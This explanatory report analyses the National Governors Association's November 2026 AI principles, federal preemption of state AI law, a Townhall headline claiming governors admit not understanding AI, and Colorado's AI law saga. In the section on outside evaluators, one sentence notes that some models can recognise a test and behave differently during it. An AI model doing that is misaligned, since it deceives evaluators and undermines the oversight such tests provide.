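# Criticism of US governors' bid for a role in AI regulation, November 2026

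## What the governors asked for

On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association (NGA) published a set of principles for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. The NGA dates from 1908 and describes itself on its *NGA News* page as the bipartisan organisation of the nation's 55 governors, who lead the fifty states and five territories. Its principles call for the federal government to address AI's national risks and for states to remain free to protect their own residents. Congress was then weighing how much state AI law to override. One House proposal, the Great American AI Act, would override some of it for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A day after the NGA's statement, the conservative site Townhall published *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), under a headline that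 criticised the governors for demanding a say anyway.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It is based on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes valid federal law supreme and requires state judges to apply it over their own state's law. Congress can preempt state law only on subjects the Constitution lets it regulate. These include interstate commerce, which covers most of what AI companies do.

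Preemption is express when Congress bars states, in the text of a statute, from legislating on a subject. It is implied when the statute has no such provision but a court finds that federal law still displaces state law. A court may find this because federal rules cover the whole field, because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state law interferes with what Congress meant to achieve. Implied preemption is harder to predict because its reach is unknown until someone sues.

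How much room a federal law leaves states depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor. States cannot let most employers pay less, but they may require more, and many do. The health warning on a cigarette packet works as a ceiling, because federal law prescribes the text and states cannot require a blunter warning on the packet. A moratorium, which bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed time, is harsher than an ordinary ceiling in one respect, because it can remove state rules without any federal rule replacing them.

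### The Governors Council

The group that drew up the principles was less than eight weeks old. On 1 October 2026 Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a Democrat and the NGA's chair, told the Associated Press that he was forming a bipartisan group of governors to respond to the threats of AI. He said he was acting because Washington had left a void (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Congress had gone home until after the midterm elections without acting. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and had just hosted the heads of AI companies at a White House meeting that Moore called a "billionaire boys club". Moore granted that the federal government had a leadership role no one else could fill, but said that in its absence "the governors cannot just sit on our hands."

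Moore objected to the form of the plan that came out of the White House meeting. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and Moore asked who in the room had argued for transparency or rules.

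Moore's group became the NGA's Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead it with two Republicans, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mike Braun of Indiana, the NGA's vice chair. Republicans had used the phrase "American AI dominance" before. In a 2025 letter, Republican governors endorsed Trump's vision of it but, in the same sentence, refused to support a provision that would have taken away states' powers to protect their people. Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) reports that Cox took a similar position in Washington in February 2026, backing the administration's ambition for American AI but not at the expense of state safety laws. His main concern was harm to children. The White House also used the phrase. The National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a digest of the administration's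 legislative framework for AI, lists "Ensuring American AI Dominance" among the framework's aims. By adopting the slogan, the Council could present its disagreement with the White House as one about how to reach a shared goal.

### The six principles

In their statement, the governors mainly asked to divide responsibility for AI between the federal government and the states. According to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the federal government would address national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would keep the flexibility to protect people and to govern how people and organisations use AI within the states' own responsibilities. Charles adds that the governors want Washington to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation.

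This comes close to the distinction, made throughout the debate, between development rules and use rules. Development rules govern how a company builds, tests and releases a model, for example by requiring it to check before release whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Use rules govern what people and organisations do with the model afterwards, for example by requiring employers to tell job applicants that software has screened them. The governors' division is less precise. It gives Washington the "national" risks of development and leaves the states a general freedom to protect people, so a state legislature could defend many development rules as protection for its residents. California enacted such a law in 2025, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. A bill would have to settle whether Washington or the states have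 authority over laws of that kind, because the division as reported can support either answer.

The most concrete requests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plan calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Both would be development rules, which the governors' own plan leaves mainly to the federal government. The reviews overlap with the independent audits that six companies accepted at the White House in September. The governors add compulsion, at least for the reporting. A statute would still need to specify which models it covers, who chooses and pays the reviewer, whether a bad review can stop a release, and how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

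A second principle is headed "Advance innovation AND protect the public". Charles quotes its argument that the country will not win the technological race if people neither trust AI's safety nor expect to benefit from it. On this view, public distrust holds the country back, and sensible rules are part of the remedy. This reverses the usual argument that regulation slows American companies down and hands the lead to China. The principle gives very little guidance to someone drafting a bill, because the sponsors of nearly any AI bill, including one that overrode every state law, would say that it does both. Cox's explanation, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety", has the same weakness.

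The governors ask for help for people whose jobs AI disrupts. In *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), the National Governors Association (NGA) press release that introduced the principles, Moore went further, saying that workers should have a voice in how employers deploy the technology. The NGA's general position on federal programmes is that Congress should not order states to do things without funding them, so the governors would resist a retraining scheme that states had to fund themselves.

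Under the principle on risk, safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes. Moore's own rules show the need for review: he told the Associated Press that parts of an AI executive order he signed in 2024 were "antiquated now". The principle applies to states as much as to Washington, so a legislature would violate it by banning a product because of one frightening news story. Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. Independent reviews and incident reports are a way to obtain it, so these two requests have a purpose beyond catching a dangerous model. Without them, a rule that safeguards must follow the evidence would favour the developers.

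The governors also say that federal and state rules should avoid duplication and conflict. This partly concedes the standard complaint of critics of state regulation, who object to a patchwork of state AI laws, each with its own definitions and paperwork. The press release describes the principles as a way to help states build "a shared national approach" and make their frameworks more consistent. So the governors accept that inconsistency is a problem and propose to reduce it through coordination. Coordination is a weak tool, because legislatures write state statutes, governors sign or veto them, and no NGA document obliges either to copy another state. States are also acting quickly. In the month before Moore announced his group, governors in Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia all issued executive orders or took other steps on AI, according to Sloan.

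Finally, rules should not favour large companies or keep small ones out of the market. This is in tension with the other requests, because safety reviews and reporting systems cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily. Lawmakers could address this by applying the heaviest duties only to developers above a certain size or to the most capable models. The principle also gives some support to uniform national rules, because differing state laws are a greater burden for a start-up that sells in every state than for Google.

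### The test for any preemption

The governors did not reject preemption outright. Stanciuc reports that on Bloomberg's weekend programme the four leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards. In the AI statement itself, according to Charles, governors warn more sharply that they will judge any effort to preempt state law against the NGA's Principles of Federalism. Most of the statement's legal content comes from its reference to those principles.

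The National Governors Association first adopted the Principles of Federalism in 1993 and left them unchanged from 2015 until September 2026, two months before the AI statement. Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they’re getting serious about states’ rights* (2026) reported from the governors' summer meeting that Stein and Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, were leading the rewrite and that AI was one reason for it. The new text lists AI among emerging conflicts between the states and Washington, along with elections, immigration and the use of the National Guard.

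Under this policy, a bill that preempts state law has to pass several tests. It must address a problem that is national in scope and that states cannot adequately handle, alone or in regional compacts. Congress must state clearly that it intends to preempt, because "preemption shall never be presumed". Preemption should go only as far as a clearly stated national objective requires. The law should also accommodate what states have already done where possible, let states with stricter standards go on enforcing them, let states with similar standards keep those, and let states enforce the national standard themselves.

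Together, these conditions would make federal AI rules a minimum that states could exceed. A federal limit on how strict state rules can be would almost by definition fail the condition on stricter standards, and a moratorium would fail it too. But the policy allows Congress to displace supplementary state laws for "a clearly articulated national interest", and supporters of preemption would say that competition with China is one. The condition on stricter standards also refers to states that "have developed" them, so on a narrow reading it protects existing laws better than later ones.

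The AI principles assign the national risks of development to Washington, but the Principles of Federalism would let a state with a stricter development rule keep it after Congress had acted. Under the second document, California's 2025 law could survive a weaker federal one. The governors could reconcile the two by saying that Washington should lead on development but that states may regulate it too. That would concede much less than the phrase "federal role" suggests, and a company hoping for a single national rule would get little from it.

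Some of what the NGA demands goes beyond what courts require. The NGA insists that only an Act of Congress may preempt state law, but a federal agency's regulation can also do so when Congress has given the agency the authority. Case law does support the NGA's opposition to presumed preemption. The NGA cites *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which a drug company argued that federal approval of its warning label shielded it from a patient's suit under Vermont law. The Supreme Court ruled for the patient, starting from the assumption that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that is its clear purpose. But this is a rule for reading statutes, and Congress can overcome it by stating its purpose plainly.

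If Congress does so, the policy lists modest remedies for governors: public criticism, lawsuits and a refusal to spend state resources on enforcing federal law. It also says that states cannot nullify a federal statute and that governors should avoid suggesting otherwise. It is firmer on federal funds, saying that any conditions on them must appear in a statute and relate to the purpose of the programme. That matters for AI because, as Charles notes, Trump has threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money in the same dispute.

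### Whom the statement speaks for

The principles are a position of the NGA as a body, and the Council's four leaders have defended them in person. That doesn't mean all 55 governors have endorsed them. The press release attributes the principles to the Council and its leaders and doesn't mention a vote of the membership. Moore said in the release that "governors from across the country agree" on AI's opportunities and risks and on keeping humans in control, but a governor could agree with that and still object to mandatory incident reports. He had also said in October that other governors from both parties planned to take part, so the Council includes more governors than its four leaders, though the number is unstated.

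The Principles of Federalism have clearer standing, because under their own terms a vote of the NGA's executive committee makes them permanent policy. Moore and Braun head that committee for 2026–27. The National Governors Association's *Highlights from the 2026 NGA Summer Meeting* (2026) lists seven other members, including Stein and Cox, so all four leaders of the Council sit on the body that sets the standard they now ask Congress to meet. The other five are Josh Green of Hawaii, Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Maura Healey of Massachusetts, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma and Phil Scott of Vermont, which gives the committee five Republicans and four Democrats. This mix is decent evidence of bipartisan support for the general rule on preemption, but weaker evidence of how far each member would go on AI.

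The membership of the National Governors Association (NGA) is also about to change. The principles address the Congress that sits from January 2027, and the NGA's *ICYMI* (2026), a report on its training forum for governors-elect, describes a "historic class" of new governors who take office in 2027. Nothing obliges them to hold to a position that the NGA adopted before they arrived.

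## The Townhall article and the remark behind its headline

Townhall published Jeff Charles's article on the afternoon of Monday 23 November 2026, the day after the NGA released its principles. The site ran it as news, separate from its opinion section, and lists Charles among its news writers. The first sentence of the headline, "Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI", is a factual claim about what some governors said. The second, "They're Demanding a Say in Regulating It Anyway", is a judgement on them, mostly because of the word "anyway". Charles may not have written the headline, since editors often do. WCBM, a talk-radio station in Moore's state of Maryland, reposted the article among its national news the same day, under the same headline.

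### What the article reports

The article is much milder than its headline. Charles first writes that several governors have "waded into the battle" over AI regulation. He names the four leaders of the Governors Council and reports that they want Congress to include governors in its discussions. He quotes Cox on innovation and safety, then quotes the longer principle that makes the same point.

The article next includes a post from the social network X containing the remark about understanding AI. Charles neither introduces the post nor comments on it. His next sentence returns to the NGA's document, which he says "further" urges federal leadership on security, infrastructure and international cooperation. He then reports the governors' warning about preemption.

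The second half of the article is about Washington. Charles sets the governors' position beside that of Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the Great American AI Act, who thought Congress could pass a bipartisan bill before the end of the year. He embeds another X post, in which a user called Choblin summarises the governors' plan. He then describes Obernolte's draft bill and moves on to the Trump administration, which had urged Congress in March to preempt state AI rules.

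This is a fair summary of the dispute, but Charles's own account of the principles omits the governors' call for independent safety reviews of frontier models and reports of serious incidents. Those requests appear only in Choblin's embedded post. Both would give officials information about AI that they now lack, which makes them the part of the plan most relevant to the headline.

Charles argues for very little in the body of the article. "Waded into" is faintly mocking, but the other loaded words favour the governors. He writes that their document cautions against "federal overreach when it comes to interfering with state laws". He may only be paraphrasing the NGA's complaint, but a writer who wanted Washington to override the states would probably have chosen more neutral terms. He never argues that the governors know too little to be involved when he describes the principles and the House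 bill.

The headline's second sentence also misrepresents the governors' request. It describes them as "demanding a say", while the body describes them as "calling for" Congress to include them in discussions. States already have a say, because they can pass AI laws on any matter that Congress has not preempted, and many have done so. The governors are mainly asking Congress not to take that power away. "Demanding a say" makes them sound like newcomers to a field the federal government already controls, when Congress had not yet passed the framework under discussion.

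### Where the remark came from

On 22 November, the day the principles came out, Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who posts on X as WarGuy_, published the post that supports the headline. As Charles reproduces it, Mohibi writes that the NGA is issuing principles for governing AI even as four governors have acknowledged that they "do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it". This is Mohibi's paraphrase, which attributes a single opinion to all four governors without quoting any of them or mentioning where they were speaking.

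The most likely source is the joint interview that Moore, Braun, Stein and Cox gave to *Bloomberg This Weekend*, which Stanciuc also reports. The number of governors, the subject and the timing all match. The show airs live on Saturdays and Sundays from 7 to 10 a.m. Eastern, according to the programme notes for an earlier edition, Bloomberg's *Governors Talk Affordability; AI Complicates Dating*. The National Governors Association posted its press release just after 8 a.m. Eastern on the Sunday, so the interview was probably part of the launch.

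In that earlier edition, Bloomberg hosted Moore and Cox with two other governors, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma and Matt Meyer of Delaware, to discuss relations between state and federal leaders. The host could easily have asked all four whether government understands AI well enough to regulate it, and four short answers of "no" would be enough to produce Mohibi's sentence. The key words would then be the host's, not the governors'. This is a guess, and other explanations fit just as well. One governor may have made the remark unprompted and the other three may not have objected. Mohibi may also not have watched the programme, since Bloomberg published a written report that day, which Stanciuc cites.

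The remark's meaning depends on which of these happened. A governor who volunteered that his own administration lacked the expertise it needed would be making a real admission, while one who answered "no" to a question about government in general would be agreeing with what many voters, and probably many members of Congress, also believe. Mohibi's post includes neither the question nor the individual answers, so readers can't tell from it which happened or whether all four governors gave the same answer. The wording of the "admission" comes from this second-hand post, so it would be a mistake to quote it as any governor's words.

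Stanciuc, writing on the same day as Charles, reports a different part of the interview, in which the governors warned Congress about overriding state laws. Her headline quotes Moore's statement in the press release, "Humans must stay in control". The two headlines about the same launch give nearly opposite first impressions of the governors, who insist on human control of AI in Stanciuc's and admit that they don't understand it in Charles's.

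### Which government the governors meant

Mohibi writes "government" without saying which one. The governors might have meant Congress and the federal agencies, or government at every level, including their own.

The first reading is plausible. If Moore said on Bloomberg that government did not understand AI, he may well have been criticizing Washington, as he did in nearly all his other complaints that autumn. When he announced his group of governors in October, he told Sloan of the Associated Press that the states had to act because the federal government had not. A few days after the principles came out, Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, interviewed him at the Maryland State House. As Curi reports in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us* (2026), Moore complained that the public was getting protection from a fast-moving technology "at a snail's pace". He blamed money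 more than ignorance, saying that members of Congress were trading stocks while they talked about protecting the public and that billionaires had too much influence over policy.

There is also evidence for the broader reading. Mohibi writes "acknowledged", a verb people normally use for a fault they share. Sloan had written in October that tech executives' warnings about AI were testing the ability of governments "at all levels" to respond. In the National Governors Association's press release, Braun says that states are "moving quickly" to ensure that their workforces and governments are "AI-ready", which presumably means they are not ready yet. However, he may have been thinking of how state offices use AI, which takes different knowledge from regulating the companies that build it.

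The broader reading is more natural. If the four governors had meant only Congress, they would probably have named it, and Mohibi would have had little reason to drop the name. On that reading, the headline is right that the governors included their own administrations in the criticism, but they included the federal government too.

### How the wording changed

The claim is stronger and more personal in Townhall's headline than in Mohibi's first sentence. The summary line that Townhall supplied for search engines and social networks is more cautious than the headline.

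| Wording | Who lacks understanding | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mohibi's first sentence, in Charles | Government | Enough understanding to regulate AI |
| Mohibi's second sentence, in Charles | Officials | Full understanding, so far |
| Townhall's summary line for Charles | Governors | More than a "limited understanding" |
| Townhall's headline for Charles | Governors | Any understanding |

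Part of the change happened in Mohibi's post. He first said that the governors doubted whether government understood AI well enough, then described AI systems as ones that officials say they "do not yet fully understand". This turned a judgement about an institution into a statement by officials about themselves, and raised the standard from understanding AI well enough to understanding it fully. Nobody fully understands the most advanced AI models, including the engineers who build them, so an official who says the same is admitting very little. Townhall's summary line kept some of this qualification with the word "limited", but the headline dropped it.

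The headline therefore conflates three claims: that the governors do not understand AI, that government does not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it, and that states should have no say in regulating it. Mohibi attributes only the second claim to the four governors. The headline states the first, and its "anyway" implies the third.

The claim about governors does not follow from the claim about government. A governor could be well informed about AI and still think that her state has too few people able to test a model, or that the companies withhold the important evidence. Whether a government understands something well enough to regulate it depends far more on its staff and the information it can obtain than on what its leader knows.

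The headline has some justification. Governors run state governments, and people often use "they" for both an institution and its head. If the four did mean government at every level, then they admitted that their own governments do not understand AI well enough to regulate it, on the same day that they published principles for regulating it. A journalist is entitled to point out that awkward combination. A headline saying that governors doubt whether government understands AI well enough to regulate it would have made that point accurately, assuming that Mohibi's paraphrase is sound. Townhall's version goes further, because understanding AI too little to regulate it is different from not understanding it.

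Changing "government" to "governors" also removes the federal government from the criticism. This distorts the dispute more than the exaggeration does, because the dispute is largely about whether Congress or the states should make the rules. The remark, as Mohibi reports it, counts against both and gives no reason to prefer either. Townhall's headline mentions only the governors' lack of understanding, so a reader could easily conclude that the people in Washington do understand.

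### What others made of the remark

In the post that Charles embeds, Mohibi calls the contrast between the principles and the remark "the central policy problem", but he does not conclude that states should stay out of AI regulation. He thinks that the principles "may help create a common starting point", and that their success will depend on turning broad ideas into rules that can keep pace with the technology. He also writes that states "are being asked to set rules", whereas Townhall's headline describes the governors as demanding that role.

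The other post in Charles's article, by Choblin, doesn't mention the remark. It covers only the governors' plan and how it would divide the work between Washington and the states. Members of the public wrote both summaries of the launch, and Townhall based its headline on the one that mentions an admission.

Moore, at least, thinks that government should act on AI now, at both state and federal level, whatever it has yet to learn. In September he set out a framework for Maryland, which Curi describes as aimed at regulating frontier developers, shielding workers from surveillance and protecting children. One of its priorities is to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models. In the Axios interview he said Congress should treat oversight of AI as an "emergency" for the first 100 hours of Democratic control. That timetable is partisan, and Curi calls Moore a potential presidential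 contender in 2028. A critic could also fairly ask how a government that does not understand AI would know what to do in 100 hours.

Even the House bill that Charles discusses alongside the governors' principles stops well short of what the headline implies. As he describes it, the draft would preempt state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use the technology while the preemption was in force.

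## Does limited understanding disqualify governors from regulating AI?

Townhall's article does not explain why not understanding AI should disqualify governors from regulating it. Critics could make at least three arguments for that view, each depending on different evidence. To test them, this section assumes that the four governors did say that government understands AI too little to regulate it.

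### Three arguments from ignorance

The competence argument is that governors should not regulate AI because officials should not regulate what they do not understand, and governors do not understand AI. The best support for the general claim about officials is that some mistakes are hard to undo. Companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may want to keep it, because it burdens their newer rivals. Other harms are never noticed. If a licensing rule keeps a cheap AI tutor out of a state, no pupil there will know to complain. Many state legislatures also meet for only a few months a year, so an error can outlast several generations of the technology. On this view, an ignorant government should wait, since it can always add a rule later.

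According to the consistency argument, the governors cannot seriously believe that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it and also ask for a role in regulating it. Congress should therefore refuse their request. A careful critic would say that governors who meant what they said would ask for staff and time before asking for authority, just as a surgeon who admits she has never learned an operation should ask for training before she asks for a patient.

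The comparative argument is that the level of government that understands AI better should regulate it, and that the federal government understands it better than the states do. On this view, Congress should write the rules and preempt the states' own. This version is the most useful to supporters of preemption because it requires only that the federal government understand AI better than the states do, even if it doesn't understand it well. A shortage of experts strengthens the argument. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do, so one federal office has a better chance of hiring enough of them than fifty state offices bidding against one another.

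Regulating with limited understanding can cause irreversible mistakes, but so can waiting. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and no later law can recall them. Nor can a law passed in 2028 undo the harm a chatbot does to a child this year. The risk of lasting mistakes is therefore mainly a reason to prefer rules that a government can easily revise.

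### How much a lawmaker has to know

Some AI rules require much more knowledge than others, but critics who question governors' competence treat AI as a single subject that an official either understands or does not.

A lawmaker needs little technical knowledge to require chatbots to identify themselves. She has to know that people sometimes mistake software for a person, and that the company running the software can tell the difference. California passed such a rule in 2018, which forbids using undisclosed bots to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. It covers any online account that runs with little or no human involvement, so it applies to bots built on today's language models as well as the scripted ones of 2018.

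Lawmakers can still get such a rule wrong. They have to decide whether it covers a human agent who sends replies drafted by software, and how often a companion app must repeat the notice. They also need to know what compliance will cost. Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative estimate of the costs of its draft rules on chatbots and automated decisions. The criticism is fair, but estimating those costs requires knowledge of businesses more than of AI.

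Requiring an outside evaluation of a frontier model, as the governors propose, takes more knowledge. A lawmaker has to know whether competent evaluators exist, how much access to the model they need, and what the state should do about a bad result, but she doesn't have to know how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois has already signed an AI safety act that requires annual independent third-party audits, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report on state AI laws.

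The competence argument is strongest against technical thresholds, which determine which models a law covers. California's 2025 law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Engineers estimate that figure for a language model with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that are active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold, yet the model performed close to the leading American models of the time. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after a user asks a question, which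 the formula leaves out entirely.

To set a training-computation threshold well, a lawmaker would need to know how closely computation tracks danger, and specialists disagree about that. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied its main reporting requirement to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25. Both governments had far more technical advice than a typical state legislature, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

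A legislature can limit the damage by making the number easy to change. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year starting in 2027. The legislature still has to act on the recommendations, so the law is slower to correct than one that lets an agency change the number itself.

The competence argument is therefore weak against disclosure rules and fairly strong against thresholds set indefinitely by statute. But it is not a reason to leave those thresholds to Congress, whose members face the same uncertainty and would find a federal statute at least as hard to amend.

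### Whether outside evaluators supply the knowledge

Outside evaluators can test models that officials cannot, but officials still have to judge the evaluators, and they can fail badly at that. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relied on credit-rating agencies to assess the safety of mortgage securities that the regulators could not value themselves. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to please them, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed.

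States have also relied on outside expertise with good results. Many require boilers to meet a code that mechanical engineers write and update, though few legislators know any metallurgy. The arrangement works because engineers have more than a century of experience with boiler failures and broadly agree on what a safe boiler is. Evaluators of frontier models have only a few years of experience and no comparable code, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

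An evaluation requirement reduces what officials have to know, but a state would still need a few people who could tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, and rules to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. It would also have to decide how much risk to accept, which is a political judgement that knowing how the model works does not settle.

This also answers much of the consistency argument. A governor can believe that government understands too little about frontier models and, for that reason, want developers to submit to evaluations and report incidents, as the principles Stanciuc describes would require. In the surgeon analogy, this is like sensibly asking to see the patient's records before operating. Chatbot disclosure rules are also consistent with that belief, since a government can require a label without understanding the model.

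Part of the objection is still valid, because the governors also want states to remain free to regulate in the meantime, including on matters where more information would help. A governor who signed a bill with a fixed technical threshold soon after admitting that government did not understand AI would owe the public an explanation of how that threshold was chosen.

State lawmakers have made the same admission and the same request before. Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology*, a report from a 2023 national meeting of legislators, describes them as admitting that they could not keep up with the technology while forming a task force to draft AI bills. Task force member Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado state senator, said the group would avoid excessive regulation because nobody could keep pace, but that some limits were necessary. His position was consistent, though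 it is less clear whether he followed it in his own bill the next year.

### Expertise in Congress and the federal agencies

Two months before the governors published their principles, Axios asked federal lawmakers and governors about their own use of AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen said they had never or rarely used it. Several hold posts that matter for AI legislation. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he didn't think he had ever used it. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, said she needed a "primer" on the subject. House Speaker Mike Johnson had told an interviewer in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever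 used AI.

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii told Axios that she did not think Congress had a proper handle on how much AI it should regulate, which is close to the admission that Mohibi attributed to the four governors. If such a remark disqualifies governors from regulating AI, it also disqualifies her colleagues in Congress.

The Axios figures cannot show that governors know more about AI than members of Congress. Congress has 535 voting members, so two dozen would be under 5 per cent of them even if everyone in the count sat there. Some were governors. Andy Beshear of Kentucky said that he saw AI summaries in Google searches but otherwise did not use the technology. The count also leaves out expertise in Congress. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, went back to university in his seventies for a master's degree in machine learning, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the House preemption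 bill, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

Using AI is also different from understanding it well enough to regulate it. Pallone said in a later statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should control it. He is right that lawmakers can write many rules without having used what they regulate. But heroin's effects have been familiar for more than a century, while AI's abilities change within months. A lawmaker who last tried a chatbot in 2023, or never tried one, could easily underestimate what current ones can do. Otterbein and colleagues quote Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, who argues that officials need to understand what AI can do before they decide what to do about it.

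Congress has made it harder for its members and staff to learn about technology. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices may use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the regulatory debate. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house source of technical advice, in 1995. An opinion article, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), argues that this left lawmakers dependent on industry, and notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. Moran, a critic of corporate influence, overstates the gap, since the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office still advise Congress on technology, though neither fully replaces the closed office.

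The comparative argument is much stronger when it concerns federal agencies. The most relevant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to test their models before release. In 2025 it published an evaluation comparing the performance and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. Few, if any, state offices could have done the same work.

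Federal agencies also have knowledge that states cannot lawfully obtain. To test whether a model would help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which answers are correct, and much of that information is classified. The Department of Energy employs people with the necessary clearances, but a governor could not assemble such a team on any budget.

The Center's expertise is good evidence for federal leadership in evaluating frontier models, but weaker evidence for stopping states from making rules. The Center was set up to test models under voluntary agreements, without the power to block a release or fine a developer. If Congress preempted state law without giving such powers to the Center or another agency, the best-informed officials would still lack authority over developers, and states would lose some of theirs. Federal expertise is also easy to share with states.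 Colorado's 2024 law used the national institute's framework for managing AI risks as one standard for judging a company's precautions. States could likewise rely on the Center's tests of frontier models if it published them or gave them to state officials in confidence.

An agency's expertise also does not ensure that Congress will use it. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. How much the federal government knows compared with the states matters less if Congress is unlikely to act.

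### Colorado's 2024 law

Critics of state regulation can make a better case from Colorado than from anything the four governors said. On 17 May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 205, which Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) described as the most far-reaching AI regulation in the country. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers and the organisations that used their systems had to take care to avoid discrimination, even if unintended.

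Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI bill despite serious doubts. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes his letter to lawmakers, which warned of a "complex compliance regime", and reports that his administration had wanted a task force instead. Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, went ahead with it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that Polis was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which he told reporters would leave "ample time" for improvements. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce thought the signing statement read more like a veto and urged other states to heed it (Richards, 2024).

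The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, made something close to the competence argument. It objected in a letter to Polis that the bill's definition of AI could cover all software and that nobody seemed to understand how the requirements would work in practice. Its members had an interest in weaker rules, but the sponsors gave the complaint some support. Almost immediately after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint letter to revise the law.

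Colorado lawmakers took two years to replace the 2024 law. Negotiations failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, so the legislature postponed the law to the end of June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened on the company's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Four days later lawmakers introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 189, based on the work of a group that Polis had convened the previous autumn. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, The Colorado Sun (2026) reports, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez called the original law "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time", according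 to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The original law never took effect, and its replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An organisation that uses AI to influence an important decision will have to tell the people affected and explain the decision in plain language to anyone who loses out. That person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October, only weeks before the start date. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, while EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

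This record supports the critics. Colorado's legislature passed a complicated law before it knew how the law would work, and the governor signed it hoping that somebody would fix it. Companies spent two years preparing for duties that kept changing, and the law gave residents no protection in the meantime. Polis later supported a Republican attempt to impose a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He had worried about differing state laws since 2024, so Colorado's experience may explain less of his support than it seems to.

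The Colorado case is weaker evidence that governors' mistakes last. The start date was so distant that the state could rewrite the law before any company had to obey it. The correction came mostly from the state's own institutions, although the lawsuit and the approaching deadline must have hurried the legislature. A federal statute with the same faults would have applied to the whole country, and no state could have tried a different approach at the same time.

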